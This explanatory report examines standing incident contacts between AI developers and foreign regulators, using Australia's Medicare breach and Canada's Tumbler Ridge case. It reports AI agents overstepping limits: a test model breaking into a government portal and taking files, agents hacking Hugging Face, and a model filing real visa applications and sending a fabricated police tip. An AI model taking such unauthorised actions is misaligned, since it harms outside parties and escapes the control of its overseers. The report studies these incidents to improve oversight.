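# Standing incident contacts between AI developers and foreign regulators

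## What a standing incident contact is and why it is set up before release

A standing incident contact is a named post at an AI company, with a counterpart in a foreign government, that the two sides agree on before anything goes wrong. Each post has a substitute for nights and holidays, and both sides have tested the channel they will use for messages. An AI incident is an event in which a model causes or nearly causes serious harm, acts without authorisation, or is stolen or seriously misused. The contact exists only to make sure that, when an incident crosses a border, someone at the company knows whom to tell and someone in the other country is ready to act.

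Most companies and governments have not yet set up a standing incident contact. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), in November 2026 companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report, while governments demanded change. That September, OpenAI reported a model's break-in at an Australian government statistics site by writing to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

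### The company and the two governments

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Its home government is the government of the country where it is based, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States. A host government is the government of any other country where the company offers the model or where the model's actions have effects. A country can therefore be a host even if the company has never sold anything there.

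The home government can reach an AI company's staff and records through its own courts and write rules for the company directly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately and assigned an official to design the process. A host government has authority over a damaged server or an injured person on its own soil, but the logs that explain what happened are usually in another country. It therefore needs the warning more and has fewer ways to force anyone to send one.

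A local office does not replace a standing incident contact. IT Brief Australia's *OpenAI hires Brent Thomas to lead public policy in ANZ* (2026) reported that OpenAI hired a senior executive in Sydney in March 2026 to lead its public policy work in Australia and New Zealand. Six months later, the company still wrote to the public mailbox. Unlike a policy lead, who talks to ministers about rules, an incident contact must have the authority to pass on technical facts at any hour.

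The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse in its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge in all directions. Incident reporting is a formal notice, usually from a company to an authority, after an event that meets set criteria. Incident response is the work of containing the damage while the incident is under way. A standing contact mainly serves reporting and response. The formal notice goes through it, and the same people then stay in touch while both sides work on the problem.

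### Four authorities that might need the warning

A warning about an AI model has to go to a specific body within a government. That might be a regulator, an AI safety institute, a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or the police, and these bodies can do quite different things with it.

A regulator can typically demand documents, order a company to fix a product or stop offering it, and impose fines. Under the EU's AI Act, this is the job of national market surveillance authorities and, for general-purpose models, the AI Office inside the European Commission. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, distinguishes withdrawing a system, which stops its further supply, from recalling it, which means getting it back from the organisations that use it or disabling it for them. Both are strong measures, but neither helps much if the company never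 supplied the system in the EU.

An AI safety institute tests models, so its staff may be the only people in a government who can judge whether a company's account of a model's behaviour is plausible, or whether other models are likely to behave the same way. But the institute usually has no enforcement powers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early-warning system, notes that the American institute has no mandate to compel incident reports. In October 2026 that institute, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two US security agencies issued practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The practices include notifying the government but are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

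A CSIRT receives reports of cyber incidents and coordinates the technical response, helping the victim fix the vulnerability and warning others who run the same software. In most countries it has little or no power to punish, which makes it easier to talk to. It is well suited to reports that a model has broken into a computer system, but poorly suited to reports that a user seems to be planning violence.

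That second kind of warning should go to the police, who can search, seize and arrest. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* mentions that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over the use of its technology in connection with the Tumbler Ridge shooting. But reporting to the police is awkward when the model itself did the damage, because the company may be reporting its own offence. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the Australian government considered a police referral after the breach there.

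*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a government recipient needs: the ability to keep sensitive information secure, the technical competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. It is hard to find all of these in one office. Institutes tend to lack the authority, and police forces probably lack the competence. The paper suggests that different bodies should receive different kinds of information, with cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies as the likely recipients in their own fields. A foreign company may then have to classify an event correctly before it knows which office to call. A single contact point removes that problem but adds a hand-over inside the government.

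### The chain from event to action

Between a model's action and a government's response, several things have to happen, normally in this order.

| Link | What happens | Can an agreed contact shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone at the company notices what the model did | Hardly |
| Decide | The company settles whether to tell the foreign government | Partly, if both sides have agreed what triggers a warning |
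| Find | Someone looks for the right office and person | Almost entirely |
| Deliver | The message reaches that person | Yes |
| Read | The recipient opens it and sees that it is urgent | Yes |
| Verify | The recipient checks the sender and the facts | The sender, yes; the facts, somewhat |
| Pass on | The recipient hands it to someone with power to act | Yes, if the government has already named that person |

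If the links follow one after another, the total delay is the sum:

$T = t_{detect} + t_{decide} + t_{find} + t_{deliver} + t_{read} + t_{verify} + t_{pass}$

A contact mainly shortens the steps after the decision, which limits what it can achieve. If detection takes 50 days, the decision 25 and everything afterwards 5, a perfect contact saves at most 5 of the 80 days, plus any time it takes off the decision. A contact becomes more valuable as companies get better at noticing what their models do. If better monitoring cuts detection to an hour and the decision to a day, the same 5 days make up most of the delay.

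AI developers still seem slow to detect and confirm incidents. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, reports that a fabricated tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. Mitiga has a commercial interest here, since it sells incident-response products, but a list of phone numbers would not shorten delays like these.

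A contact might help with detection only when the victim notices first, as sometimes happens. A host government that sees strange traffic or gets a strange message could ask the company whether one of its models is behind it. That only works if something in the traffic points to a particular developer, and often nothing does. In GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, Zaheed Kara recommends that developers make their agents' actions more reliably attributable.

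The decision to report is harder to classify. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in October 2026 that the company contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is "confident" it has identified an incident, but he gave no deadline for becoming confident. He also said that some governments want a deep analysis first while others want to know at once, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. A company that has to guess which a government wants has a reason to wait, and an agreement can settle that question once.

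Early notice has a drawback. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines assuming a finished root-cause analysis produce premature, unreliable reports. A first message with little detail shortens the decision but adds back some of that time at verification, because the host government must do checking that the company skipped. This is probably still worthwhile, because the two sides can then check at the same time instead of one after the other. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, came round to this view at an Australian parliamentary inquiry, saying it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

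The last link depends on the government alone, which may be able to receive reports without being able to act on them, as the Forum also points out. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes standing working groups, similar to those that coordinate the protection of critical infrastructure in the United States, so that someone is responsible for each kind of incident before it occurs.

The sum does not include the updates that follow the first warning. As the company learns more about what its model touched and the government learns more about what broke, they send each other questions and answers, and each message adds another delivery and reading delay. If the two offices are half a world apart and neither has anyone on duty at night, a single exchange can take a day.

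### What takes too long to settle in a crisis

A standing contact saves time largely through work done months earlier, most of it on identity, authority, legal terms and a secure way to communicate.

The recipient first has to establish who sent the report, because an email from a stranger claiming that an AI has broken into a government server looks like a hoax. According to Tom's Hardware, the responsible minister admitted that the Australian mailbox attracted hoaxes and that staff checked it once a day. A recipient who knows the sender and can call back on a known number can confirm the sender's identity in about a minute, then start checking whether the report is correct.

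Authority means that the contact on each side is allowed to take the steps an incident requires. At the company, an engineer who knows the facts may need sign-off from legal, communications and security staff before telling a foreign state anything. In the government, the official who reads the message may have no right to order a system offline or brief another ministry. Organisations can settle this beforehand with a delegation memo, but if they wait until an incident, they first have to find the people who can sign it.

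The legal terms take the longest to settle. A company's lawyers will want to know whether a report counts as an admission, who else may see it, and whether telling one agency obliges the company to tell another. The Frontier Model Forum notes that if voluntary sharing exposes a company to reporting requirements, the company will limit what it shares. Even though the Forum's members have broadly similar interests, they had to build legal arrangements covering intellectual property and antitrust law before they could exchange safety information with each other.

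A secure route matters because the message may describe a weakness that nobody has yet repaired. The two sides need to exchange encryption keys or agree on a protected system, set up a fallback in case the incident takes down the usual one, and test the arrangement. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, finds that existing incident-response models do not fit the risks of frontier AI. It calls for exercises with AI-specific scenarios and playbooks for each role, including regulators.

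A published list of contacts removes most of the search for an address, but that search is only a small part of the preparation. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires the Commission to publish a list of national single points of contact, according to the glossary of the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

The case for preparing in advance rests mostly on reasoning and professional judgement. The Forum states that organisations with tested procedures and existing relationships respond better than those that build them under pressure, but it offers no measurements. The reasoning is still fairly strong, because the people who must approve legal terms are rarely the ones working on the incident, and they have no extra time during it.

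### What "before release" can mean

The deadline for setting up the contact, "before release", is clear for one of the ways a model can affect a country, but much less clear for the others.

The clear case is a product launch, when a company opens its service to customers in a country on a known day. The contact should exist by then. EU law calls this "placing on the market", which means making a system or general-purpose model available on the Union market for the first time. The supply must be part of a commercial activity, but the service can be free.

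When other firms resell a model, the developer may not know its release date in each country. A cloud provider may offer the model to its own customers in a country where the developer has no presence, or another firm may build the model into a product and sell that. In both cases the reseller sets the release date. Warnings may also have to go through an extra step, from the reseller to the developer or the other way round. Participants in a May 2026 workshop held by the US standards agency NIST called for stronger contract terms on incident notification between such firms, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

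Some developers publish their model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone with suitable hardware run the model. Kolt and colleagues contrast these developers with companies that keep the weights and give access only through their own interface. Published weights become available in every country on the same date. After that, the developer generally cannot see who uses the model or switch it off, so a host government that calls the contact will get little more than expertise.

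Incidents can happen during internal testing, which has no release date. The Australian breach happened "during internal training and evaluation", according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It was not an isolated case. Between July and October 2026, four developers disclosed about thirty accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or evaluation, and about half reached an outside party, by a count in TechRadar. Hoefer recounts that one of Anthropic's models was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department site and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over two separate months. The same mistake could as easily have affected another country's website.

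The law treats internal use of AI systems unevenly. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compare the main American and European texts. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Both impose separate duties for internal use, some of which depend on whether that use is "extensive", a term neither statute defines. Kwon and Casper add that an internal system may move from experiments into daily work without a clear point of deployment, often with weaker safeguards than the public version.

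In the EU the dispute is over another term, "putting into service", which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reads those words as covering internal deployment, and Kwon and Casper lean the same way. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Even if "putting into service" covers internal deployment, it concerns use in the Union. A test that runs on servers in California and unintentionally reaches a European ministry's website does not easily fit that phrase, although other parts of the Act might still apply.

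A contact set up on launch day would therefore have come too late for the incident that made contacts a political issue. A better deadline is the launch in that country or the first time the developer runs a capable model with tools and an open internet connection, whichever comes first. No company can negotiate terms with every government before a training run, so for most countries, meeting the earlier deadline can only mean having a working address, probably that of the national CSIRT, and having checked that somebody answers.

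## Late warnings in Australia and Canada in 2026

Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare health insurance scheme, had a working address for security warnings, and its staff read what came in. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI wrote to that address about a break-in that one of its models had carried out almost twelve weeks earlier. The Prime Minister's office did not learn of it until nine days after that.

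The Australian dates below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time (AEST) unless marked otherwise. They follow a timeline that Information Age compiled from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in Australian government files. Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, tabled these in parliament on 23 November after Senator Fatima Payman requested them. Most news reports date the break-in to 18 June because it was still the morning of 18 June in California, though it was already 19 June in Australia. The email reached Australia on 10 September, when it was 9 September in California. The press usually says OpenAI was silent for 84 days, counting from the Californian date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. Counted in either time zone alone, the gap is 83 days.

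### From the break-in to the Prime Minister's office

In June, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release, without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to a company statement reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics. The model tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal agency. It then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures, took public and non-public files, and wrote files to the server.

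The damage was small. The portal holds no individual medical records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", as Information Age reported in September. The case is useful mainly because outsiders can now date almost every step from the event to the government's response.

| When (AEST) | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The model enters the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
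| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the event by this date | 54 |
| 1 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meets Marles | 74 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails the public mailbox | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| 14 September | Its cyber security staff start to check the claim | 87 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability; the agency tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 88 |
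| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator know | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

### Up to 54 days before anyone noticed

OpenAI found the entry only because its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, which led the company to search billions of earlier training and evaluation runs for other victims. The security team had written up the Medicare entry by 12 August, and possibly a few days earlier, so this stage lasted at most 54 days and the next at least 29.

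Nobody in the Australian government noticed the breach either. Albanese said the official investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it, according to the Cyprus Mail. Even the best-run contact would have gone unused until August, because no victim was asking questions and no company knew about the break-in.

Better monitoring shortens this stage. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would watch the training of new models more closely, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI has also tightened network restrictions on its research models, which should make such break-ins rarer and easier to spot.

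### The 29 days between the record and the email

OpenAI had an internal record from 12 August that one of its models had entered a foreign government's server, and it wrote to that government on 10 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws partly on the Guardian's reporting, the company said it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

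OpenAI's wait did not produce an accurate report. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys used to log in to a system. In its public statement less than three weeks later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. This matters because an agency that thinks its credentials are safe has no reason to replace them. There were still reasons to wait. Early reports can be unreliable, and Australian officials were soon asking whether OpenAI had committed an offence, so its lawyers had reason to be careful with every sentence. Rules that limit how authorities may use a report can ease that worry.

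OpenAI had high-level access to the government during those weeks. Altman, its chief executive, met Marles face to face on 1 September, nine days before the email and 20 days after the latest possible date of the internal record. The break-in did not come up, according to *Culmea ironiei*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 based on Guardian Australia's coverage. Marles later confirmed that Altman had not mentioned it. Either news of the break-in had not reached Altman in almost three weeks, or he knew and did not raise it at the meeting. In both cases, his access to ministers did not work as a warning channel, probably because nobody had given him that job. Executives also have obvious reasons not to open such a meeting with bad news.

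Contact between leaders worked much better from the government to the company. Once Albanese knew, he spoke to Altman directly, and Altman conceded that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch", Tom's Hardware reported.

There is no public breakdown of how OpenAI spent the 29 days, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of them a ready-made contact would have saved. Antena 3 reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams both worked on the email and used AI for some of the wording and formatting before people checked the final version. Kwon had told the inquiry that he did not think staff had used AI to draft it, but that he would check. The fact that two departments worked on the email suggests that some of the time went on internal sign-off. Some may also have gone on finding an address.

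OpenAI's rules for publishing incidents do not explain why it was slow to tell those affected privately. On 16 September, US time, the company published a framework for reporting the misbehaviour of its models, along with six reports, none of which mentioned the Australian case. Under the framework, incidents that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", apparently for security reasons, since publicising a weakness before the owner has repaired it can help attackers find it. That is also a reason to tell the owner privately as early as possible. OpenAI did not defend the delay for long. Kwon told the inquiry that the response "was not good enough" and that the company should have informed those affected much earlier. He promised immediate notification and regular updates from now on.

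Dave Orr, head of safeguards at the rival developer Anthropic, told the same hearing that his firm would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". That period starts only once a company learns what its model has done, which took Anthropic 72 days in its Philadelphia case.

### Nine days inside the government

OpenAI sent its email at 9.42am California time, which was 2.42am in Canberra. Services Australia has a Cyber Security Operation Centre that works around the clock, but the email went to the agency's public mailbox, which was checked once a day.

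A daily check should catch a message within 24 hours, but this one waited 35 and a half, so the check on 10 September either took place before 2.42am or missed the email. Services Australia's security staff opened it on Friday afternoon, 11 September, and began working out what it meant. On Monday they started testing whether the vulnerability was real, while Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up". Analysts in the operations centre worked on it overnight. On Tuesday the agency confirmed the vulnerability with help from penetration testers, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

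Once the checking started, it took about a day. The weekend accounted for most of the time between reading the email and confirming it. A call to the operations centre from a known person at OpenAI might have started the work at once, since the centre's analysts were also there on Saturday and Sunday. This is a guess about how people would have behaved, but a reasonable one, because the same analysts worked through Monday night when asked.

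OpenAI had offered in the email to brief the agency's security teams and supply evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September, a week after its own staff had confirmed the vulnerability. It is sensible to check a stranger's claim independently, particularly when the mailbox is known for hoaxes. But the agency also went without OpenAI's logs, the best available record of what the model had done on the agency's server. The agency's own tests could confirm the vulnerability but could not so easily show which files an intruder had taken in June.

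The last four days of delay occurred within the Australian government, not at the company. On Tuesday 15 September, Services Australia told the Australian Cyber Security Centre about the breach. The centre is part of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. The Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, whose staff know most about how models behave, did not learn of the breach until Saturday 19 September, nine days after the email.

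This last delay probably did not leave the server exposed for longer, because repairs and security hardening were already under way on Monday 14 September, before anyone at the centre of government knew. But it gave the government less time to prepare. In the tabled messages, staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready to, and the company did publish its misalignment framework in the middle of those four days. Besides speeding up warnings, a standing contact lets the two sides agree on when to go public.

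OpenAI's statement covered activity at four public bodies, including two run by state governments, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. Marles said in September that the interactions with the three sites other than Medicare appeared "entirely normal". But OpenAI described failed attempts to get around access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and said it was unclear how far the Victorian information was meant to be accessible. A contact in Canberra would therefore need a list of people to call in the states, or it would have to start another search for the right state office.

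### What a standing contact would have saved

The Australian dates can now go into the delay sum. The time OpenAI spent finding an address is somewhere inside the 29 days, and delivery by email took no time worth counting, which leaves five terms:

$T = 54 + 29 + 1.5 + 3.5 + 4 = 92$ days

The terms are, in order, the time before OpenAI noticed, the time it then took to write, the time the message waited in the mailbox, the time the agency spent checking, and the time it took to tell the rest of the government. Detection accounts for nearly three fifths of the total, the decision to write for almost a third, and the government's share for about a tenth.

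The table compares what happened with two alternatives. In the first, the only change is that OpenAI and the Australian government have a standing contact with people on duty at both ends. In the second, they have also agreed that OpenAI will send a first warning within three days of recording an incident, roughly what Orr claimed for Anthropic. Both alternatives allow a full day for checking the facts, because the checking took about that long once staff began.

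| Stage | What happened (days) | With a standing contact | With a contact and a three-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI notices | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| OpenAI decides and writes | 29 | 29 | 3 |
| Services Australia reads the message | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Services Australia checks it | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The rest of the government learns | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 92 | 84 | 58 |

On these figures, the contact alone saves about eight days out of 92. The three-day reporting rule saves 26, about three times as many, and would do so even if OpenAI still wrote to the public mailbox.

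That comparison may understate the value of a contact, which could also have led OpenAI to write sooner. People want to get a formal notice right before they send it to a public mailbox. It is easier to call someone you know, say that you have found something but are not yet sure what it is, and promise to call again tomorrow. If a contact had cut the 29 days by even a third, it would have saved more time there than in Canberra. The meeting on 1 September is evidence against this, because OpenAI's most senior executive was in the same room as the deputy prime minister and the company still waited to finish its investigation. OpenAI needed to decide to speak before it had all the facts, and an introduction does not bring about that decision. An agreed deadline might, as might a contact whose written instructions include a deadline.

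The value of the saved days depends on the purpose. For protecting the server, the important date is 14 September, when repairs began. A perfect contact could have brought that forward by about four days, after 83 days in which anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it. It would also have given the Prime Minister about eight days' more notice.

Faster detection would shift the balance considerably. If OpenAI had noticed the entry within a day, with everything else the same, the Prime Minister's office would have known after 39 days, or after 31 with a contact. With a contact and the three-day rule, it would have known after five. In an ongoing incident, such as an agent still moving through a hospital's network when the company noticed it, the nine days inside the government could matter more than the rest of the delay, because a warning could still limit the damage. The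 Medicare breach was over before anyone knew about it, so it is a weak test of how much a contact helps during an emergency.

A taskforce led by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet is reviewing whether the government's procedures suit AI-related incidents, alongside work on a reporting law planned for 2027. Five other bodies are helping, including the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. OpenAI promised its own task force, with independent Australian experts, to improve notification and coordination with the government, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reported.

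### Tumbler Ridge and the referral threshold

In Canada, seven months before the email to Services Australia, OpenAI warned no one outside the company. Its systems had detected the danger months before the killings, and its staff had reviewed the case and decided not to call the police.

In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, OpenAI's vice president of global policy said that an automated system had flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that the company had sent it to human reviewers (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer the case to law enforcement. They banned the account but did not refer it, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was the threshold for referral at the time. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, an 18-year-old, killed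 eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

OpenAI's detection worked, but it decided not to contact the police, so none of the later steps in the delay sum took place. Even if OpenAI had had a senior Canadian police officer's mobile number in June 2025, its reviewers would have had no reason under their own rules to call it.

OpenAI seems to have been able to reach the police when it chose to. After the attacker's name became public, the company discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account despite the ban, and O'Leary wrote that it reported this account to law enforcement as soon as it found it. The second account also shows how a ban without a referral can fall short, because OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return missed her, and nobody outside the company knew there was anything to watch for.

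A contact might still have had some indirect effect. A reviewer with a doubtful case could have asked a trusted officer for advice without making a formal referral, and the officer might have known things about the person that the reviewer could not. But asking would give the police a user's name and private conversations on evidence that the company had judged too thin to report. O'Leary's letter emphasizes the privacy of OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users. Letting reviewers discuss cases below the referral threshold with police would in effect lower the threshold, and somebody would have to decide openly to do that.

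OpenAI lowered its threshold. According to O'Leary, the company had worked for several months with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, and had made its criteria more flexible. They now cover users who may be about to commit violence even if they never mention a target, a method or a time. She wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria if it discovered it today. The revision apparently began before the shooting. O'Leary did not mention any re-examination of accounts banned under the old criteria, which might have brought this one up in time. In Australia, by contrast, OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach by going back over old records.

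A looser threshold has drawbacks too. Among hundreds of millions of users, many will write about violence because they are angry, unwell or working on a novel, and each mistaken referral can send police to the home of someone who has done nothing wrong. It also gives police more reports to sort through to find the dangerous cases. O'Leary does not discuss in the letter how OpenAI weighed these drawbacks when it set its new criteria.

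### The contact that ministers asked for

OpenAI promised a contact under political pressure. After the Wall Street Journal reported what the company had known, Solomon summoned its safety team to Ottawa and met them with three other ministers on 24 February. *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* (Osman, 2026) reports that the ministers threatened to change the law quickly if OpenAI did not improve how it escalated safety concerns to the police. O'Leary sent her letter two days after the meeting.

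O'Leary promised that OpenAI would "establish direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement authorities", and wrote that the ministers had requested this. The contacts are meant to get information to the authorities quickly when OpenAI refers a case of possible real-world violence. She gave no names, date or hours of duty, and did not mention a way for the police to reach the company. She also did not mention other kinds of incident, such as a model breaking into a Canadian server.

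Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, so speed was not the problem there. A contact of this kind would help if reviewers expected an attack within hours and needed to reach the right police force at once. That is plausible enough to make the contact worth having. But the letter's promise about referral criteria is the one relevant to what went wrong in 2025.

On the day of the letter, David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, similarly called the changes "cold comfort" and argued that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when there are no apparent consequences for missing them. He wanted national standards for when an AI company must contact the police. Taylor Owen, who directs a centre on media, technology and democracy at McGill University and sits on the federal government's expert panel on online safety, objected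 to the ministers using the threat of regulation to make companies improve voluntarily. He thought regulation should be used to ensure that companies comply.

At the time, Solomon and Marc Miller, the culture minister, were drafting legislation on privacy and online harms and had not decided whether it would cover chatbots. British Columbia later filed a lawsuit that names both Altman and the company. There appears to be no public record of whether the promised police contacts are in place. This is a problem because a host government that negotiates a contact after a tragedy needs some way to show that the post exists and that somebody answers.

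The promise did not carry over to other countries either. By 26 February 2026, the date of O'Leary's letter, Canada's ministers had told OpenAI in person that they wanted a direct line to the company. Six and a half months later, when OpenAI had to warn the Australian government about its own model, it emailed a Services Australia mailbox for the public. The Canadian police contacts would have been no use in Australia, and they would have been the wrong office for a break-in anyway. But OpenAI could have asked every government where it operates about setting up a direct line, and the email suggests that it had not.

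## Who holds the post at the company and in the government

OpenAI had people dealing with the Australian government well before one of its models broke into the Medicare portal, but it apparently did not know whom to write to about the break-in. *OpenAI expands to Sydney despite company's 'code red' call*, in Mediaweek, reports that the company opened its first Australian office in Sydney in December 2025 and that the treasurer of New South Wales spoke at the launch. Before that, someone at the company had told an official in Canberra in confidence that the announcement was coming, and asked whether the minister would like to comment. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) published that email in its disclosure log.

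### Four possible holders at the company

A company could give the post to a local legal representative, its policy or sales office, its security team, or a round-the-clock duty officer. Companies differ, so the table shows only the usual arrangement.

| Holder | Learns of an incident? | May speak for the company? | Answers at night? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local legal representative | Only if the company passes it on | On legal compliance, within a written mandate | Rarely |
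| Policy or sales office | Late, if at all | On policy and business | Only as a favour |
| Security team | First, or nearly | On technical facts, often after legal review | Often, through an on-call rota |
| Duty officer | As soon as colleagues call | As far as standing instructions allow | Yes |

The security team is closest to the facts. OpenAI's security team wrote the email to Services Australia that Information Age reproduces in part. The team explained that the model had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. The agency's staff could start testing from that description. But the email went out four weeks after the team had recorded the break-in, so a team that knows what happened may still lack the authority or instructions to tell anyone.

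OpenAI has since published a procedure for cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Cases that affect a third party go to the "Slow Track", which has no fixed timetable. The person holding the post therefore has to be told as soon as an investigator suspects that a model touched somebody else's system, because waiting for the investigation to end would delay any warning.

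A company's policy staff know which minister is responsible for what, which helps when a case grows beyond one agency. But they do not see security logs, and colleagues have no routine reason to tell them about a strange test run. They also work to win goodwill or contracts from the same government, so they have more reason than an engineer to delay reporting an incident until a convenient time.

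Night cover matters because developers and host governments rarely work at the same time. In September, a nine-to-five day in San Francisco overlaps with one in Canberra for a single hour, four days a week, and doesn't overlap with one in Seoul or Brussels. A large developer can easily afford to keep one person on shift at all times. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or in practice five or six, to allow for leave and illness.

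The duty officer knows only what colleagues pass on and may be too junior to speak for the company. Standing instructions can solve the second problem by allowing the officer to tell a government, without further approval, which system a model may have entered and when the next call will come. Lawyers can clear that wording months ahead, and the officer can leave causes and blame to the investigators.

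The best arrangement is probably a duty officer inside the security team, with a lawyer and the local policy lead on call. But the Tumbler Ridge case was the responsibility of the staff who review user accounts, and the police contacts that O'Leary promised Canada are for referrals of that kind. A company that wants to give a country a single phone number needs to make both the security team and the account reviewers reachable through it.

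### What Article 54 of the EU's AI Act requires

EU law often requires companies from outside the Union to appoint a representative there. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists this duty in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act, the NIS2 cybersecurity directive and the rules on medical devices, among others. The AI Act extends it to providers of high-risk AI systems and providers of general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, one of the Act's recitals describes the representative as the provider's "contact person established in the Union" (online copy by DATUREX, a German data protection firm).

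Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the Union by written mandate before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and holds the provider's contact details for the authorities. The AI Office and national authorities may contact the representative in addition to the company or instead of it. Open-source models are exempt unless they present systemic risks, a category meant for the most capable models. The full text is at artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

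Almost all of the representative's work concerns documents. The representative has to cooperate "upon a reasoned request", so an authority must already know enough about an incident to explain why it is asking. Article 54 sets no office hours or response time, and the Act requires the provider, not the representative, to report incidents.

The representative must contact the authorities unprompted only if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act. It must then end its mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. Hiding a serious incident could be such a breach, in which case a representative that discovered a cover-up would have to resign and report it. The AI Office would get a warning but lose its contact inside the Union at the same time.

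Deadlines tied to a launch, such as the one in Article 54, suit test models poorly. If an unreleased model entered a ministry's server in Vienna and the developer already sold other models in the EU, the Austrians would have an obvious person to call in the developer's representative. But the representative's mandate concerns compliance with the Act, and it probably would not oblige them to do anything about a model that was never on the market.

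### South Korea's domestic representative

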